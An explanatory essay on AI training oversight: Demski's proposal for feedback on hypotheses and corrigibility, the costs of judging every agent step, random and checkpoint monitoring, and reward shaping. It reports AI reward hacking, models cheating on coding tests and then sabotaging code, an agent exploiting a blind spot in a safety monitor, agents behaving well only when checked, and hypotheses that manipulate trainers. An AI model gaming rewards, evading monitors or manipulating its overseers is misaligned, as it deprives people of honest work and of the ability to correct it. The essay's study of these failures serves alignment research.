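According to Demski, an inserted trader can vote against another trader, even though traders bet only on statements, by working out the other's orders and placing the opposite ones. Suppose the reward rule is a trader that buys 100 shares in "hiding this error from the reviewer is a good step". An inserted trader can sell 100 of the same shares, so the two orders cancel and the price stays where the other traders put it. The inserted trader needs enough money to keep this up. Demski also mentions more direct methods, such as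 letting the trainer change the traders' weights or letting traders bet on one another's weights.

Demski calls this a simple, weak notion of corrigibility, which roughly means that a system accepts correction from the people in charge of it. The trainer can make any change to the system by expressing it as a trader, and the system "in some sense" has no incentive to avoid the change. He admits that he still has to work out in what sense this is true.

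His example is a system that predicts what its user will tell it. If it expects the user to say soon that staying still is best, it will stay still immediately. In the market analogy, traders who expect a share to cost 95 cents tomorrow will buy it today until it costs about 95 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. If the user doesn't want the system to stop early, the feedback can include a time, such as "stay still from now until I tell you otherwise." The user can give this instruction because complete feedback also covers how the system should treat feedback.

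If a system always moved towards the feedback it expected, the coding agent could expect a misleading summary to win the reviewer's approval and count that approval in advance as evidence that the summary is good. Demski therefore wants the system to learn which feedback is legitimate. It accepts all the feedback it has already received, but it may distrust feedback it expects to receive, and trainers should teach it to distrust whatever it would get by manipulating people. The agent would then not treat approval that depends on a misleading summary as a reason to write one. The system also has to work to keep future feedback legitimate.

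Giving a system a notion of legitimate feedback creates another danger, which Demski lists as an open problem. A system that considers some future feedback corrupt has a reason to modify itself to ignore that feedback. If it is wrong about which feedback is corrupt, it will ignore the people who could correct it. But a system with no notion of legitimacy may have a reason to manipulate those people. Demski asks whether a design can avoid both incentives and doesn't offer one.

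### Necessary but not sufficient

Demski doesn't claim that complete feedback makes a system safe. A hypothesis with enough initial weight could buy shares in a set of statements that, once the system acts on them, lead the trainer to reinforce those same statements. The hypothesis would then gain influence by manipulating the trainer. Demski treats hypotheses with aims of their own as a separate problem and says that the trainer has to give feedback against them. The trainer can do this only if they can recognise such a hypothesis.

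Even here, he thinks complete feedback improves on reinforcement learning in one way. When reward is the only feedback, every hypothesis has the same incentive to get it. With complete feedback, different hypotheses compete for different kinds of approval, and the trainer can directly reject the hypothesis that whatever the user rewards is good.

He claims that complete feedback is necessary "in some sense", because without it a system always has bad hypotheses that no feedback can rule out. In reinforcement learning, these include hypotheses that predict high reward from seizing control of the reward signal or manipulating the people who give it. Another of his examples is the "human simulator", which predicts what people will believe instead of what is true.

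Whether this makes complete feedback necessary for safety depends on how much safety the trainers require. If they must be able to rule out every bad hypothesis, complete feedback is necessary almost by definition. But they might accept bad hypotheses that are very unlikely to begin with. If the reward rule starts with a probability of one in a million, 1,000 scores that both rules predict will leave that probability unchanged, and under this weaker standard the trainers don't need to rule out the reward rule.

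That favourable start gives little protection, however, if the judge has consistent biases. Each mistake of the kind described earlier multiplies the odds in favour of the reward rule by 99, so three predictable mistakes would multiply them by about 970,000 and bring a one-in-a-million hypothesis to almost even odds. This is only a rough illustration, because it assumes that the reward rule predicts the mistakes with near certainty, which a real hypothesis probably wouldn't.

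The proposal is also unfinished. A commenter asked Demski to spell out the mathematics, including how inserting a trader counts as feedback and whether ordinary reinforcement learning fits the same description. Demski agreed completely. He thought the idea deserved a better write-up than this text, which had begun as a quick private message. He expected a modified version of the logical induction criterion to provide the missing guarantees.

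### Are these beliefs or desires?

The most detailed criticism came from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who found the proposal confusing because logical induction is about beliefs and corrigibility is about desires. He said it might be good to be able to make an AI believe that the sky is green if he wanted it to, but that this would be an odd example of accepting correction. He thinks there are good reasons to keep beliefs and desires separate, since people can find a plan desirable but implausible, or the reverse.

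Demski replied that a logical inductor can estimate uncertain quantities, and that a designer can use one of them to represent how desirable something is. He also would not treat a system that only has beliefs as harmless, because any system that can learn a wide enough range of hypotheses can learn some that act like agents, and training it on what is true and false can't rule those out. Predictions also affect the world if people look at them. A user could ask a good enough predictor what he will do next, given that he will soon own a terrible weapon, and follow the answer as a plan.

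Byrnes accepted part of this and made it more precise. Suppose a larger system reads the predictor's expectations about its own actions and carries them out. Whether it expects to stand up or to stay seated, the expectation will come true, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one it forms. Byrnes believes that the human brain has a separate system for this, which evaluates expectations as good or bad. He would not object to Demski's feedback if it only selected among expectations that would all come true, though he would call that setting preferences. Demski agreed that the theory leaves this choice open and that a designer could make it in an agent-like way, so by this point the two mostly disagreed about vocabulary.

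### Editing against the grain

Byrnes's other, more practical worry was that training may find a way around a trainer's edits. Training constantly adjusts a system to reduce some measure of error, so it will push against an edit that increases that error. For example, an AI that is supposed to have false beliefs about biological weapons would run into contradictions whenever it learned more biology. Both of them preferred a system that has accurate knowledge and declines to share the dangerous parts.

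The calculation with two rules helps show when this objection applies. As long as both rules predict every score, cutting the reward rule's weight doesn't increase the error, so training doesn't push the weight back up. The trainer is choosing between options that fit the data equally well, as with the choice between standing and sitting.

If the judge makes predictable mistakes, however, a single one can outweigh the trainer's intervention. After the intervention, the odds were 15 to 1 in favour of the intended rule. One mistake that the reward rule predicted divides those odds by 99, which lowers the intended rule's probability from 94% to about 13%. The trainer would have to keep suppressing the reward rule, or make the system treat the verdict on the rule as stronger evidence than the scores. So when the judge is biased, feedback on hypotheses can't just be added to ordinary training.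 It also has to change how the system interprets the judge's scores, which *Learning Normativity* calls for but doesn't yet provide.

### Evaluating the future with today's values

Byrnes also asked whether observation-utility agents already solve the problem, at least in principle. An ordinary reinforcement learner, as alignment theorists often imagine it, predicts what its reward system will output and acts to increase that number. If it could rewire the reward system to output more, it would. An observation-utility agent instead uses its current evaluation system to score possible futures. The current system gives no extra points to a future in which someone has rewired it, so the agent has no incentive to tamper.

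Byrnes had learned of these agents from Demski, who had already argued in *Stable Pointers to Value II* that they solve only what he calls the easy problem of wireheading, in which the designers have the right evaluation system and just need the agent to use it properly. The hard problem is to get such a system. If it has to capture how much people like a plan, the designers must define "how much people like it", and an agent can usually manipulate whatever they define. If it learns from labelled examples instead, the hypothesis about labels is a problem again.

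Approval-directed agents, such as Christiano's Arthur, avoid the hard problem by involving people in the process. Demski asks how anyone could trust the agent's learned model of what people approve of. That model is also a hypothesis about scores, and a model of the judge's habits could fit the scores better than a model of good work.

Byrnes's suggestion therefore removes one reason to tamper with the reward, and designers may well want it for that. But it doesn't let trainers distinguish the intended evaluation from one that agrees with it on every example they have labelled.

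### Who judges the judge of thoughts?

After the bridge example, Demski developed the idea of feedback on hypotheses into what he calls process-level feedback, in which a trainer tells a system that a pattern of thinking is good or bad without having to justify this by the pattern's consequences. For example, a trainer might object when a coding agent decides what to fix by guessing what the reviewers will check, even if its guesses lead to the right repairs.

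A trainer could in principle examine the hypotheses in a Bayesian system and strike out the bad ones, but striking out one hypothesis teaches the system nothing about the others. Because people can't approve every thought by hand, a verdict on one hypothesis has to carry over to others like it.

Trainers could add a second level, with hypotheses about which first-level hypotheses are bad. They would judge a few hundred first-level hypotheses, and the second level would learn from those verdicts to judge the rest. But the second level can go wrong in the same way as the first. One of its hypotheses might be "reject hypotheses that aim at reward" and another "reject hypotheses that the trainers would notice aim at reward". If the trainers noticed every bad hypothesis among those they examined, both would fit all the verdicts, and a prior of 0.6 to 0.4 between them would again stay unchanged.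 The second would let through the reward-seeking hypotheses that the trainers would not notice. A third level supervising the second would have the same weakness, as would any level above it.

Demski's proposed solution is to apply feedback to the whole process behind a thought, including the parts that evaluate other parts, so that no top level escapes judgement. People can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so he also wants lessons from one level to carry over to the rest. For example, the lesson that a rule for fixing code should not optimise for the judge's reactions would also apply to a rule for choosing such rules.

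One commenter thought a few people working part-time could probably build this in a few years. The system could keep a log of its thoughts, and a component could read the log, judge it and modify the system, sometimes including itself. The commenter saw a risk that the component would remove its own ability to make further improvements. Demski agreed that no single part of the problem need take many years, but said the difficulty lies in solving all the parts together. Hypotheses would have to make claims about how to evaluate hypotheses, so the support for a hypothesis could depend on that same support. A new observation would shift some hypotheses' weights directly, which would change how much support the hypotheses give one another and so shift the weights again. He couldn't say how such updates should work and suspected they would have to break Bayes' rule.

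Better tools for looking inside networks wouldn't settle this, because Demski's stated aim is to design the system one would want if one had "magical transparency tools". Existing learning theory doesn't help much either. Its guarantees for Bayesian learners cover how well they predict observations, but not how well they generalise from feedback on their own hypotheses.

### What trained systems have done

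Experiments can show whether systems trained on good behaviour learn the wrong rule, though they can't show that a hypothesis is impossible to rule out. In one form of this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that its trainers didn't intend.

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Scoring every step wouldn't have prevented this, because in training a step towards the coin was also a step to the right, so "get the coin" and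 "run to the right" earned the same rewards.

But the trainers could fix this without access to the agent's hypotheses, by placing the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels. "Run to the right" is a narrow rule, like "make the tests pass", and more varied situations would expose it. CoinRun supports the general point that good scores don't show which rule the agent learned, but it provides little evidence about Demski's stronger claim, which concerns rules that no situation can expose.

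*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) offers a closer test, using language models. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real training tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in situations its training hadn't covered, such as by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Approving its behaviour in the situations trainers judged hadn't removed whatever caused the misbehaviour elsewhere.

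The researchers then repeated the training with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Both runs rewarded the same kind of action, so the scores alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that cheating against the trainers' wishes strengthens something like "ignore what the trainers want", while cheating with permission doesn't.

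This is good evidence that scores for actions don't determine which rule a model learns, and it also weakens the case that complete feedback is necessary in practice. The trainers influenced which rule the model learned by changing one part of the prompt, even though they couldn't find or inspect any hypothesis. But they had to know in advance what kind of cheating to expect, and they could judge the result only by testing the model's behaviour further. They would have missed a bad rule that produced good behaviour in all of those tests.

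Some researchers would rather accommodate an unwanted rule than rely on removing it. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, centres on an AI that mostly wants to help but also has a drive to score well, which makes its safety work sloppy. The two rules share control of this AI. The essay calls the case "somewhat similar to the current situation", which is an opinion rather than a measurement. Because the drive for high scores takes little to satisfy, the essay proposes satisfying it so that the AI can concentrate on work that people find hard to check. It still recommends trying first to prevent unintended motivations.

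## What it costs to judge every action

Judging every action in a training run takes

attempts × steps per attempt × seconds per judgement

of somebody's time. A million attempts of 50 steps each, at 10 seconds per judgement, come to 500 million seconds, or about 139,000 hours. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 69 years. If they also scored four alternatives at every step, they would need almost 350.

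Ten seconds is optimistic for the work agents now do. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label agents' actions on a desktop computer. A typical task might involve building a spreadsheet and copying its chart into a report. A language model split each task into subgoals, and people checked and corrected the list. For each step, the annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 person-hours, or about four and a half minutes each. At that pace, the million attempts would take more than 1,800 working years.

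### Watching every frame

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and counted certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as letting the paddle get close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four hours, one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked any action that would have caused a catastrophe. The team then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the researcher.

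They broke down the human time as

seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The middle number is how many frames a human has to check to find one attempted catastrophe, and it rises as the agent improves. Once the agent had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe in only about one frame in 100,000. If the researchers had started with such an agent, they would have needed 110 days of non-stop watching to collect the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimated at least a year.

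The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but not in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying that level. After 16 million frames, it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

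Robotics researchers still have people ready to take over from a learning robot, but they are automating the monitoring. Some methods request human help only when a situation looks unfamiliar or risky. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learned system decides when to interrupt the robot, which correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over as a backstop.

### Asking about one per cent

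Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took the opposite approach and asked people about less than 1% of what the agent did. The agents never saw the true score of their game or task. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned to assign a score to every step so that the scores explained these choices. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the total scores of the steps in the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

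*e*^*S*₁ / (*e*^*S*₁ + *e*^*S*₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, the prediction is 73%. The agent then trained on the network's score for each step, so it received a score for every action even though people had seen very few of them.

Simulated robots trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. The researchers estimated that an Atari game required about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computing. They concluded that saving more human time would bring diminishing returns.

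A learned judge like this scores every step, but most of its scores are estimates of what a person would have said, and they become less accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. People therefore had to keep judging throughout training, though less and less often.

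The experiments also give a reason not to ask people about single actions, even when there is time. People judging very short clips spent most of their effort understanding the situation. Longer clips gave the network more information per judgement, and single frames would have required many more judgements for the same result.

### What AI judges cost and what they miss

Language models now do much of this judging, and they are far cheaper than people. Wang and colleagues compared several models with their human annotators. The table shows the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, both at their highest reasoning setting. Scores are out of 100 and weight "yes" and "no" answers equally, so guessing scores about 50 at best on the yes-or-no questions.

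| | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the step aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Average | 95.4 | 82.0 | 75.7 |
| Cost for all 305 tasks | over 5,000 hours | $249.60 | $15.45 |

At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the human labels would have cost at least $100,000, or 400 times as much as the best AI judge. That judge costs about 82 cents per attempt, and Luna costs about 5 cents. A large developer could afford to judge a million attempts of similar length with either one, at about $820,000 for the best judge or $51,000 for Luna.

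These averages make the judges look more useful than they are, however. Both models are nearly as good as people at noticing that an agent has finished part of a task, but a trainer could often learn that from an ordinary test. Step feedback is supposed to add a judgment of whether each step helped, and the cheap judge is barely better than guessing at that. Wang and colleagues point out that the question can be ambiguous. A step might add a feature to a program and also introduce a bug. Even so, people agreed with one another about whether a step helped far more often than the models agreed with them.

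*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in agents that search the web, use software tools and talk to customers. Experts labelled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and two experts gave the same label 89.1% of the time. Three AI models matched the final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, even though the experts could see the models' answers while labelling. These models were older than the GPT-5.6 judges, so current models may do better. Fan and colleagues also tested 20 models as judges and found that they tended to give positive labels and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes.

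A trainer can save more by having the AI judge read less. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a language model supplies part of the training reward by judging whole attempts. On 100 attempts that people also labelled, the model agreed with them on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. But a judge that sees only results can miss faults in the agent's steps. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model that read only the user's request and the agent's reply missed faults that the same model could find when told to check each step.

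### Labels computed from results

Trainers can also score a step without a judge by finishing the attempt many times from that step and counting how often it succeeds. Emadi cites *Math-Shepherd* (2024) as an example of automatic step labelling. The method takes almost no human labour if a program can check the results, but it takes a lot of computing. Running eight continuations from each step of a 50-step attempt adds 9,800 steps, 196 times the length of the original attempt. The total grows with the square of the attempt's length, because longer attempts have more steps to score and more steps left to finish.

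Continuations from the same step also tend to share its errors. In Emadi's test with a language model on school mathematics problems, their results had a correlation of about 0.49, so even many continuations carried only about as much information as two independent ones. This limits what a trainer can learn about a type of step from one example. It matters less for scoring that example, because continuations sampled independently from a step average out to the step's true chance of success.

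More importantly, labels computed this way depend on the outcome. Suppose the coding agent opens a file that reveals the hidden tests. Many continuations from there will pass by copying the expected answers, so opening the file gets a high score. A person who judged the step before seeing any results could have objected. Computed labels can help with credit assignment, but they can't provide the approval that MONA requires.

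### Checking a random sample

A trainer might not need to judge every step. Suppose a judge scores each step with probability *p*, and the trainer divides each score by *p* and counts unjudged steps as 0. A step whose true score is *r* then has an expected score of

*p* · (*r*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) · 0 = *r*

so the estimate is unbiased, for the same reason as in the EXP3 algorithm. Its variance is the expected square minus the square of the expectation:

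*p* · (*r*/*p*)² − *r*² = *r*² · (1/*p* − 1)

If the judge checks 2% of steps, the million attempts take about 2,800 hours instead of 139,000, or 1.4 working years instead of 69. Checking fewer steps adds variance equal to 49 times the squared score. A step with a score of 1 is scaled up to 50 when it is checked, which happens one time in 50, and counted as 0 otherwise, giving a standard deviation of 7. Averaging over 10,000 similar steps reduces the error to 0.07. This works for common kinds of step, but rare kinds don't occur often enough to average out the error.

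The trainer can reduce this noise by having a cheap AI judge score every step and a person check a random 2%. If the AI judge scores a step *b* and the person would score it *r*, the trainer uses *b* when the step is unchecked and *b* + (*r* − *b*)/*p* when it is checked, where *p* is the fraction checked. The average is still *r*, so the human checks correct even a systematic bias in the AI judge. The added variance is now (*r* − *b*)² · (1/*p* − 1), which shrinks as the two scores get closer. If they differ by 0.1, it is 0.49 instead of 49.

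When a model learns from average scores, checking every action mostly reduces noise, so a trainer can check as many actions as the task needs. The calculation assumes that the checks are random and that training uses the scores without distorting them. Golubev and colleagues' method, for example, divides by the standard deviation of a group of scores, which would break the exact guarantee because random checking also changes the standard deviation.

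Random checks are also bad at finding rare disasters. If an agent takes ten disastrous steps among 50 million, randomly checking 2% of steps gives only an 18% chance of catching any of the ten, and the harm will already have happened. That's why Saunders and colleagues had a person approve every action before the game carried it out.

### When rare checks deter

Ticket inspectors don't check every passenger, because a large fine can make up for a small chance of being caught. The same calculation applies to an agent. Suppose an improper step brings the agent a gain of *G*, the judge checks it with probability *p* and recognises the fault with probability *q*, and the trainer then subtracts a penalty of *F*. The step doesn't pay if

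*p* · *q* · *F* > *G*

If 2% of steps are checked at random and the judge is perfect, the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain from a fault to deter it. If the judge recognises only 70% of faults, the penalty must exceed 71 times the gain. Dividing scores by *p*, the fraction of steps checked, raises the penalty automatically, so a deduction of 1 becomes 50. On average, random checks then deter faults as well as checking every step with a deduction of 1.

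But large penalties make false alarms more harmful. If the penalty is 100 times the gain and the judge wrongly penalizes 5% of proper steps, proper steps lose a tenth of *G* on average. Since AI judges have trouble telling exploration from mistakes, an agent might learn to stop exploring.

Unlike a passenger weighing a fine, an agent in training has to experience a penalty to learn from it, and it can forget. Saunders and colleagues trained some agents with penalties alone, without blocking any actions. In Pong and Road Runner, every catastrophe brought a penalty larger than the total reward an agent could get in a whole game, but the agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting, because an agent that had learned to avoid catastrophes had to cause one now and then to relearn how bad they were. If a penalty that always follows a behaviour doesn't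 eliminate it, a penalty that follows 2% of the time is unlikely to. In Space Invaders, large penalties weren't possible, because the training method limited every reward to between −1 and 1.

The inequality also assumes that the agent can't tell which steps the judge will check. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a setting where a human supervisor gives the rewards and sometimes leaves. During those absences the task and its rewards stay the same, but the agent can't see the rewards. If the agent can tell when the supervisor is away, *p* for those steps is zero, and no penalty is large enough.

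### Spending checks where they matter

A trainer can try to check the most informative steps instead of checking at random. In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides when to ask, and it sees the reward for an action only if it accepts a fixed penalty. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning* that the hard part is estimating how much an answer will improve later decisions. Calculating this exactly is intractable even when the agent only chooses repeatedly among slot machines, so they rely on heuristics.

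The number of judgements an agent needs depends on where it has a choice, as well as on the length of the task. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives two small examples in which the agent knows where each action leads but not what reward it brings. In the first, the agent has no choice until a fork near the end, so it should ask only about the actions at the fork. In the second, the fork comes at the beginning, and every reward along both branches affects which is better, so the agent should ask about every step.

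Sometimes a check interferes with the work. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of an agent that uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter to look inside makes the machinery move wildly and ruin the paperclips. The essay proves a limit on the regret of an agent that must run disruptive experiments to find out how well it is doing. The result assumes that no mistake is irreversible and that the reward leaves some observable trace, because checking can't help without one.

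### Spacing the checkpoints

Emadi asks where an inspector should place a limited number of checkpoints in a long process. Evidence about a step fades with every later step, but at a checkpoint the inspector can see the work while some of that evidence remains. The hardest step to judge is therefore the one at the start of the longest stretch without a checkpoint. If evidence fades at the same rate throughout, it is best to space the checkpoints evenly. With *m* evenly spaced checkpoints in a process of *H* steps, the longest stretch is *H*/(*m* + 1) steps, rounded up.

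Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, with the contraction rate of 0.85 and the signal strength of 0.2 from the earlier example, and a checkpoint costs as much as the final test. Emadi's formula then gives these approximate minimums for detecting a mistake at the hardest step:

| Checkpoints | Longest stretch | Attempts needed | Tests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57 million | 57 million |
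| 1 | 50 | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 130 | 650 |
| 9 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| 19 | 5 | 11 | 230 |
| 99 | 1 | 6 | 590 |

The first few checkpoints save a great deal of work. Beyond about 20, each additional checkpoint adds more work than it saves, and checking after every step takes more than twice as many tests as checking after every fifth. The exact numbers depend on the assumed contraction rate.

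If some steps obscure the evidence more than others, spacing checkpoints evenly is no longer best. Emadi proves that the inspector can minimise the number of checkpoints by placing each one as late as the number of available results allows. This puts checkpoints closest together where the evidence fades fastest. With 10,000 results and the same signal strength, a stretch between checkpoints can be about 46 steps long at a contraction rate of 0.85, but only about 21 at 0.70.

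Longer tasks need almost proportionally more checkpoints. To keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially with the number of steps, *H*, the number of checkpoints must grow at least as fast as *H*/log *H*. If a task grows from 100 steps to 10,000, the logarithm doubles, so the trainer needs about 50 times as many checkpoints. Sparse checking reduces the amount of judging per attempt, but that amount still grows with the length of the task.

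A schedule that is good for finding mistakes may be bad for deterring them. An agent can learn to behave well just before evenly spaced checkpoints, which is a reason to vary their timing. A checkpoint also examines the state of the work, so it may reveal the function that the coding agent broke at step 15, but the judge has to look at the action itself to catch that the agent read a private file and closed it again.

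## How step scores are gamed

An agent scored at every step has more ways to collect points without doing its job. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they still wrote step rewards by hand.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent that steers at random will hardly ever get there, so they also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. Adding rewards to guide a learner in this way is called reward shaping.

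The agent earned points for riding towards the goal and lost none for riding away from it. It therefore learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer adds 3 points for every move to the next position. Riding straight to the goal now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. But moving forward one position and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can always raise its score by making another detour, and with no time limit it has no reason ever to reach the goal.

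Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem in robot soccer, where a player that earns points for getting the ball may collect so many that goals hardly matter to its score.

### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of step reward that avoids this. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which should be higher the more promising the situation is. Moving from *s* to a new situation *s*′ then earns an extra

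*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the weight that makes later rewards count for less.

In Klassen's example, *γ* is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still gains an extra 3 points, but a move back now loses 3. Together they earn 2 − 4 = −2, the same total as before the designer added the extra points.

This works for any route. With *γ* = 1, the extra rewards over an attempt of *T* steps add up to

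[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ᴛ) − Φ(*s*ᴛ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ᴛ) − Φ(*s*₀)

because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A loop ends where it began, so it earns nothing extra. If *γ* is below 1, the middle terms still cancel once each reward has its proper weight, and the total is *γ*ᵀΦ(*s*ᴛ) − Φ(*s*₀). If the potential at the end of every attempt is 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The agent can't influence that number, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best.

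The potential must return to 0 when the attempt ends. Suppose the trainers use a judge's estimate of how finished the invoice repair looks as the potential, and it rises from 0 to 0.9 during the attempt. If the agent keeps the 0.9 when it submits, it is rewarded for making a broken repair look finished. Resetting the potential to 0 on submission removes that gain, so the agent keeps only the reward from the test result.

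The advantage that Jia and colleagues recommend as a step score also has this form, with the reference policy's average result as the potential. This explains why their guarantee holds even for a bad reference policy. A bad potential can slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding rewards of this form has the same effect on every update as building the potentials into the learner's initial estimates.

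### What the theorem doesn't cover

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling all the rewards, can lead to a worse policy in some task unless the designer knows more about the task.

Most judges' scores don't have the required form. Suppose the coding agent rewrites a line and then restores the original, and a judge scores each step 0.9 because both seem sensible. Potentials that depend on the code would give the two steps a total of 0, since the code ends up where it started, but the judge's scores total 1.8. Designers often accept the risk that an agent will exploit this. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes in robot learning have relied on simpler rewards that lack the guarantee. Without it, a designer has to watch what the agent does and fix the rewards when something goes wrong.

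The guarantee also preserves the effects of any faults in the original reward, because the best policy under that reward stays the best. If deleting the tax calculation is the best way to pass the tests, it remains the best way whatever potentials are chosen. To discourage a method that works, trainers need step scores that can change which policy is best, and such scores can also change it for the worse. The theorem therefore supports the claim that step feedback can safely speed up learning, but not that it lets people safely approve the agent's methods.

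### Ten decent steps beat five better ones

A process reward model typically scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1. The trainers then have to combine the scores, and the rule they choose determines what the model can exploit. Compare a solution of ten steps that each score 0.9 with a solution of five steps that each score 0.95:

| Rule | Ten steps at 0.9 | Five steps at 0.95 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
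| Sum | 9.0 | 4.75 | Ten steps |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.95 | Five steps |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | Five steps |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.77 | Five steps |

Adding up step scores rewards padding. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models trained on step scores can reach very high totals by repeating unnecessary steps. Myopic training, as in MONA, counts only each step's own score. This would stop the bicycle from circling, since a move away from the goal earns nothing itself, but it might not stop padding, since a safe restatement can still score higher than a risky new idea.

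The average is also easy to game. A solution with one bad step scored 0.2 and four good steps scored 0.95 averages 0.8. Adding twenty harmless restatements scored 0.99 raises the average to 0.95 without fixing the bad step.

These restatements don't raise the score under the minimum rule, and they lower it slightly under the product rule. But both rules favour solutions with few steps. Under the product rule, a single step scored 0.85 beats ten steps scored 0.98 each. A model can therefore raise its score by putting all its work into one step, which the judge may find harder to check.

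Emadi shows that the sum of step scores can be the wrong target even if the judge never makes a mistake. In a proof, one wrong step is enough to ruin the result. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Summing step scores can rank a less successful agent above a more successful one. Suppose one agent makes exactly one mistake in every 100-step proof it attempts, while another makes none in half its attempts and four in the other half. The first agent scores higher, averaging 99 correct steps to the second's 98, but it never produces a valid proof, while the second succeeds half the time.

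The product measures what matters here, but an agent learns little from it at first because almost every early attempt contains a mistake. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the agent improves. This suits tasks where every step has to be right. But in the invoice repair, the agent can undo a bad edit, and a rule based on the minimum or the product would still punish it for that edit after it had fixed the problem.

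### "Happy Birthday"

*Stop Summation* shows how quickly a model can exploit a good judge. The researchers trained a process reward model on OpenAI's 800,000 human labels. It slightly outperformed the best model previously reported on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. They then used its scores to train language models on mathematics problems.

When the step scores were added up, training collapsed after 25 updates. The judge scored the opening steps, in which the model thought about the problem, higher than the steps that solved it, so the model learned to think about problems without ever solving them. After 80 updates, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

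The researchers replaced the sum with a rule based on the worst step. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7, so that the third is clearly wrong. If each step's credit is its own score plus all later ones, the credits are

1.9, 1.0, 0.2, 0.7

and even the wrong step earns something. Under the new rule, the worst step and every step before it get the lowest score, and later steps get 0:

−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0

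In practice, the researchers used a smooth approximation, which gives low scores far more weight than high ones. Training was now stable for more than 200 updates. The model reached 49.3% on the benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on whether its answers were correct, and on one benchmark it needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. These are the best results saved during training. After 270 updates, the judge's scores rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, and something similar happened in every run that used step scores alone.

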